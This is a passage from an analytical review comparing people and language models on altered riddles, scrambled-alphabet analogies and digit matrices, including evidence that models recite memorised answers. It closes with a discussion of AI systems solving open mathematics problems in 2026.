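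The longer chains of thought in *The First Impression Problem* resemble an override of this kind, with the conflict showing up as extra checking. The volume-control example resembles rationalization. Both can happen in reasoning-trained models, but the evidence on syllogisms fits override better, because reasoning there mostly replaces wrong verdicts with right ones. If the models were rationalizing their first verdicts, CE would stay about the same.

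Models also seem to correct themselves more often than people do. In the two-response experiments, about 12% of people's correct final answers on incongruent syllogisms replaced a wrong first answer. If a model's direct answer counts as its first, the accuracies that Bertolazzi and colleagues report imply at least 22% for Qwen3-14B and 29% for Qwen2.5-32B. The classic view that deliberation corrects intuition may therefore describe these models better than it describes people. However, the people could stop thinking after a few seconds, while the models were prompted to reason step by step.

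## How do people do on the same altered problems, and what does the comparison show?

People cope better than most language models when someone removes the trick from a familiar riddle or scrambles the alphabet in a simple letter puzzle. But these comparisons provide little evidence about reasoning-trained models, because nearly all the models tested answered without reasoning first. The best model in the riddle study was more accurate than people on the riddles both with and without the trick. Failures on altered problems suggest that a model's success on the originals came partly from memory. The failures don't show how far the model is from general intelligence, and AI systems have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

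### Riddles with the trick removed

In one well-known riddle, something lives when you feed it and dies when you give it water, and the answer is fire. If the riddle is changed so that the thing thrives on water, the answer is a plant, or almost any other living thing, and a solver who still says "fire" is reciting the original answer. In another riddle, three girls share one umbrella on the way to school, and none of them gets wet because it isn't raining. In the altered version, they have three umbrellas on a rainy day, so the umbrellas keep them dry.

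*The Riddle Riddle*, by four researchers at Princeton, uses 30 such pairs. Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred people each answered three riddles and three trick-free versions on paper, with no time limit. The researchers accepted some unexpected answers that solved the problem logically.

The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test, explained below.

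| | Riddles | Trick-free versions | Drop (points) | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | −30.0 | |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 34.2 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 | 13 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 | 9 |
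| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 | 13 |

People and models were about equally accurate overall (65.8% and 67.9%), but models did well on the riddles and people did well on the trick-free versions. Models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to trick-free versions, while people had taken the riddle literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to riddles.

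People's scores don't prove that they reason flexibly, because a solver who takes every question literally would also do well on the trick-free versions and badly on the riddles. How often they changed their approach is better evidence. People looked for a trick or an unusual meaning in 63.3% of the riddles and only 11.6% of the trick-free versions. The models did so in 82.7% of the riddles and 49.7% of the trick-free versions.

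Gemini 3.1 Pro was an important exception to the averages. It looked for a trick in about 98% of the riddles and 3% of the trick-free versions, so it adapted more than people did, and it was also more accurate on both. The researchers conclude that current models haven't achieved flexible reasoning, but this fits the other eight models much better than it fits Gemini.

A few answer keys are debatable. In one trick-free version, two fathers and two sons catch four fish, and one of them says there is enough for one each. The key requires four people, but a grandfather, a father and a son could also have one each, with a fish left over. Such items are too rare to explain a 34-point drop.

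### Remembered riddles

The researchers tested whether the models had memorized the original riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. All nine models could finish a riddle about an echo almost exactly, but there were other riddles that none of them could finish.

Models that recalled more riddles were more accurate on the original riddles, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A model that recalled a particular riddle well was also more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve the altered version without the trick. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. With that increase, a model that had a 50% chance of being right on each would then have a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the altered version.

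This is good evidence of recitation. A more capable model or an easier topic should raise accuracy on both versions, but recall raised accuracy on the original riddles and lowered it on the trick-free ones. Still, a model can remember a riddle without reciting its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored 51 points higher on the trick-free versions.

The human results don't show how well people resist a remembered answer. The researchers discarded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, so most of the remaining participants had no answer to remember. For them, the trick-free version was an easy question, whereas the models had often memorised the original. A closer comparison would test people who know the riddles well. They might do worse, since people are also prone to the Einstellung effect, a bias towards familiar solutions.

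### Which models were thinking?

The researchers report that no model ran with thinking mode on, so they didn't set out to test deliberation. But they also report using default settings except for turning thinking off for Qwen3.5, and both Gemini models think by default. Google's documentation page *Gemini thinking* lists the default as "on" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and "on (high)" for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

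It would have been hard to run either Gemini model without thinking. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't support even the "minimal" setting, which comes closest to turning thinking off. Users can't disable thinking in Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a reply to Belen_Cebrian in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash problems while trying to deactivate thinking*. But GPT-5.4 probably did answer without thinking, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* lists its default reasoning effort as "none".

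Most likely, then, the two Gemini models thought before answering and the rest did not. If so, the results don't clearly show whether thinking helps, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop of the nine models and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second largest. The two models differ in their training as well as in how they think, so the newer one's smaller drop could have several causes. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro at low and high thinking settings, or GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and on, would better isolate the effect of thinking. Switching thinking on made almost no difference on the altered puzzles of RoR-Bench, though the models tested there were from early 2025.

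### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A second comparison involves changed-rule tasks. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what should *ijkl* become? Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved most kinds of these letter-string analogies better than students at their university, UCLA.

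To test whether this ability depended on the familiar alphabet, critics reordered the letters. One of their scrambled alphabets begins *x y l k w b f z t n* and ends *u o p d i c s e*. If *bfzt* becomes *bfzn*, what should *pdic* become? In this alphabet *n* follows *t* and *s* follows *c*, so the answer is *pdis*. A solver who used the usual alphabet might give *pdid*.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) compared three OpenAI models with 263 people recruited online. The researchers altered the alphabet by moving between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced it with an invented alphabet of symbols. Some problems also had up to three complications, such as doubling the letters or reversing their order. The table gives average accuracy over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

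| | No complications | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder problems. On problems with three complications, neither people nor models did much worse in an altered alphabet, but both already did so badly in the normal one that their accuracy could not fall much further.

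When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 for the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, it was always right, and it named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time even when letters had moved. The models' mistakes therefore didn't come from misreading the new alphabet. As in Wu and colleagues' base-9 sums, the model applied the rule correctly in a simple question but often failed to use it in a harder one.

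Lewis and Mitchell found an even clearer contrast on digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues had also introduced in 2023. These are three-by-three grids of numbers that follow a pattern, with one number missing. In the original problems, the missing number was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

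| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 scored about 10 points higher than people on the original grids but 29 points lower when the gap moved. In a separate check it located the gap correctly in all nine positions, so it could apparently parse the layout. Replacing the digits hardly mattered, which shows that an unfamiliar version isn't always harder for a model. Researchers may not be able to predict which changes will matter.

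### Was the difficulty only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already answered an earlier round of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that scrambled alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because a solver must find two letters' positions in an unfamiliar list to work out how far apart they are. Language models are known to count badly, so on this view GPT-4 could understand an analogy and still get the answer wrong by miscounting.

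They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 used the code, unprompted, to look up the letters' positions, and solved about as many problems as the 196 people in their experiment. It did much worse without code. Its mistakes were also fairly similar to people's. GPT-4 followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example in 46% of its wrong answers, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data.

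Lewis and Mitchell reply that nobody needs to know that *b* is the sixth letter to see that *f* comes after it. They add that code helped less with sorting letters or repairing a sequence, and that Webb and colleagues didn't test alphabets made of symbols. The comprehension checks support their first point, since GPT-4 could find neighbouring letters without code. But many of the problems required moving two letters along the alphabet, so the checks didn't cover everything the model had to do.

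The experiment also changed more than whether GPT-4 used code. Without code, the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, GPT-4 usually wrote a long chain of thought. Some of the improvement could have come from this reasoning rather than from the code, and the experiment can't show how much. The comparison with people also used only 120 problems, because the researchers marked GPT-4's longer answers by hand.

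The result still counts against the strongest version of the criticism, because a model that could only match remembered letter strings could not have used the positions after looking them up. GPT-4 seems to have identified what the analogy required, though it may not have been able to do it in an immediate answer.

Neither side tested a reasoning-trained model, and Lewis and Mitchell left those models and chain-of-thought prompting for later work. Results on other changed-rule tasks suggest that current models would do much better than GPT-4 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, loses only four points on planning problems when random strings replace all the names. For now, the conclusion that people are more robust than models on letter-string analogies applies only to models from 2023 and earlier that had to answer immediately.

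### From failed puzzles to general intelligence

Some critics draw a larger conclusion from failures like these. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that language models often lack general, robust reasoning abilities. The Princeton researchers call the choice of a suitable strategy a core feature of intelligence and conclude that current models don't have it. Neither group estimates how far models are from general intelligence, but others could build an argument for a large distance from the same evidence:

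1. A generally intelligent solver can use what it knows on unfamiliar problems, as long as they require no new knowledge or skill.
2. An altered problem requires no more knowledge or skill than the original, and often requires less.
3. Models solve the originals but fail many of the altered versions.
4. So their success on the originals comes largely from recitation.
5. Their other successes probably have the same source, because most tests resemble something in the training data.
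6. So the models are far from general intelligence.

The second premise is hard to dispute for the trick-free riddles and for many RoR-Bench puzzles, such as the drifting boat. It is less certain for scrambled alphabets, because of the dispute over counting, and for swapped programming symbols, because even a capable solver would need practice. The third premise holds for most models in these studies, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro on riddles.

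The evidence that models recite answers in general is weaker than the evidence that they recite some. The memory test shows that recall influenced the models' answers to 30 riddles. It can't show where their programming or planning abilities come from, and a model may recite one kind of answer but work out another. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar mixture in people, who reason better about drinking ages than about letters and numbers but are still able to reason.

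The failures also don't show how far models are from general intelligence. To judge that, you would need some idea of what it would take to fix the fault. The Princeton researchers leave open whether training on a few altered riddles would fix it, and whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles. The failures would suggest a small gap if a little training were enough to stop models reciting in general, but a large one if each new kind of alteration required its own training.

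### People fail too, but do they fail differently?

People also do badly on unfamiliar problems. They solved only about a quarter of the letter-string analogies with three complications and half of the riddles. They also judge syllogisms partly by whether they believe the conclusion. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tests models on classic psychology problems that people often get wrong. If failure on unfamiliar problems ruled out general intelligence, it would rule it out for people too.

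Defenders of the argument can answer that the pattern of failure matters more than the amount. People mostly fail on hard problems, while models also fail on easy ones that resemble a different problem, such as a riddle without a trick or a grid with its gap in a new place. A solver like this could pass every familiar test and still make an elementary mistake after a small change. This matters in practice because anyone who used the original digit matrices to choose between GPT-4 and a person would have chosen wrongly for grids with a different layout.

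But the evidence for such a difference is mixed. In these studies, the difference is clearest on trick-free riddles, where most of the people had no memorized answer to repeat, and on digit matrices, where the models had to answer immediately. Some failures look much the same in people and models. Both are more accurate on syllogisms when a conclusion's believability matches its validity, and GPT-4's wrong answers to letter-string analogies followed a simpler valid rule about as often as people's did.

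Failing in a different pattern from people also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has less general ability. Webb and colleagues point out that thinking involves many separable processes, and that there is no reason to expect them to go together in a machine as they do in people. A person who can solve hard equations can almost always count a list of letters, but a model may solve the equations and fail to count the letters. In that case, its overall ability depends on which tasks you include, and comparing it with people on only one kind of task would be misleading.

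The failures therefore support only the narrower conclusion that high accuracy on a familiar problem is weaker evidence of ability in most of these models than in people, because the models are more likely to have seen the problem before and to do worse on a variant. This is a good reason to test variants before relying on a model, but it isn't an estimate of how intelligent the model is.

### What a fair comparison needs

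Several of these results might have been different if people and models had worked under the same conditions. Instructions are the easiest condition to match, and the riddle study came close, since both groups gave one answer and a short explanation. But identical wording isn't always fair. Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt based on the instructions they had given people, including a worked example, and all the models did worse with it than with a shorter prompt. They reported the results from the shorter prompt, which favors the models.

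The comparison was much less equal on **time**. People had as long as they liked for the riddles and 20 to 30 minutes for the 14 problems in the letter-string study, while GPT-4 had to answer at once. This mixes the question of whether models reason worse than people with the question of whether anyone reasons worse without time to think. A fair test would give both time to think or give it to neither, for instance by making people answer within a few seconds.

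**Practice** is harder to equalise. Models have read far more riddles than any person, which helps them on the originals and hurts them on the altered versions. One useful comparison would alter problems that both people and models know well, to test whether each can set aside a remembered answer. Another would use problems new to both, to test reasoning without help or interference from memory. The riddle study made neither comparison, because the models often knew the originals and the people mostly didn't.

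Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 run code but gave people no equivalent tool, arguing that people don't need code to count a list. This is reasonable for testing whether GPT-4 understands analogies, but not for comparing how well GPT-4 and people do the whole task. For that comparison, both should have the tools they would normally use, or neither should have any.

The choice of people and the number of attempts also affect the result. The people Lewis and Mitchell recruited online did better on the simplest letter-string analogies than the UCLA students in the original study, so GPT-3 could be above or below "human level" depending on the sample. In the riddle study, each person answered six questions once, while each model answered all 60 ten times. Ten attempts by one model show how consistent that model is, but they aren't equivalent to answers from ten people, who differ in knowledge and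 ability.

### Open problems solved in 2026

The argument from altered problems also has to account for AI's results in mathematics. An open problem has no published solution, so a model can't solve it by recalling the answer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which an Anthropic employee proved in November 2026 with internal Claude models.

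The largest set of results came from OpenAI in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372 of them, with 63% fully solved and important special cases solved in another 27%. Most took about three hours of ordinary computing. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a model might find by searching through many cases, and the rest were general proofs.

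These results make it hard to defend the fifth step of the argument, which attributes all success to resemblance to training data. Two explanations remain for how a system that can prove new theorems could also respond to an altered riddle with the original riddle's answer.

The more generous explanation is that the model has a real, general ability to reason, and that it recites because of a separate fault in identifying the question. A famous open problem is stated precisely and is known to have resisted the usual methods. An altered riddle looks like a question with a known answer, so a model that misses the change never starts to reason about it. Some of the proofs do seem to go beyond habitual methods. One of the OpenAI results concerns whether an algorithm could determine, for any equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they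 couldn't define the whole numbers within the fractions in the way they needed, and the model's proof doesn't require such a definition. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the 372 papers with "clever new ideas".

The more sceptical explanation is that the model succeeds by applying remembered methods very widely. It has read far more mathematics than any person, so it can try combinations of techniques from distant fields that no specialist would think of, and discard those that don't work. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two very different problems. Leech and colleagues note that another of the OpenAI papers, which made unprecedented progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The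 model also produced results on only about 9% of the problems it received, as one might expect if it needed a suitable technique to exist already.

These explanations are more similar than they appear. A solver that finds the right known method for a new problem isn't reciting, and has done much of what people mean by reasoning. Sauer says it is common wisdom that human mathematicians also have only a few tricks that they reuse, and he still calls the two AI solutions "deeply creative."

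Mistakes are also easier to find in a proof than in an answer such as "fire", which fits the familiar version of the riddle. A system can therefore be extremely good at problems with a reliable check and still give memorized answers to problems without one.

It is also unclear how far a single model has both abilities. The riddle study used public models from 2026 and earlier, while internal models that nobody has reported testing on altered riddles settled the Riemann hypothesis. To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know how the models found their proofs, but OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its results.
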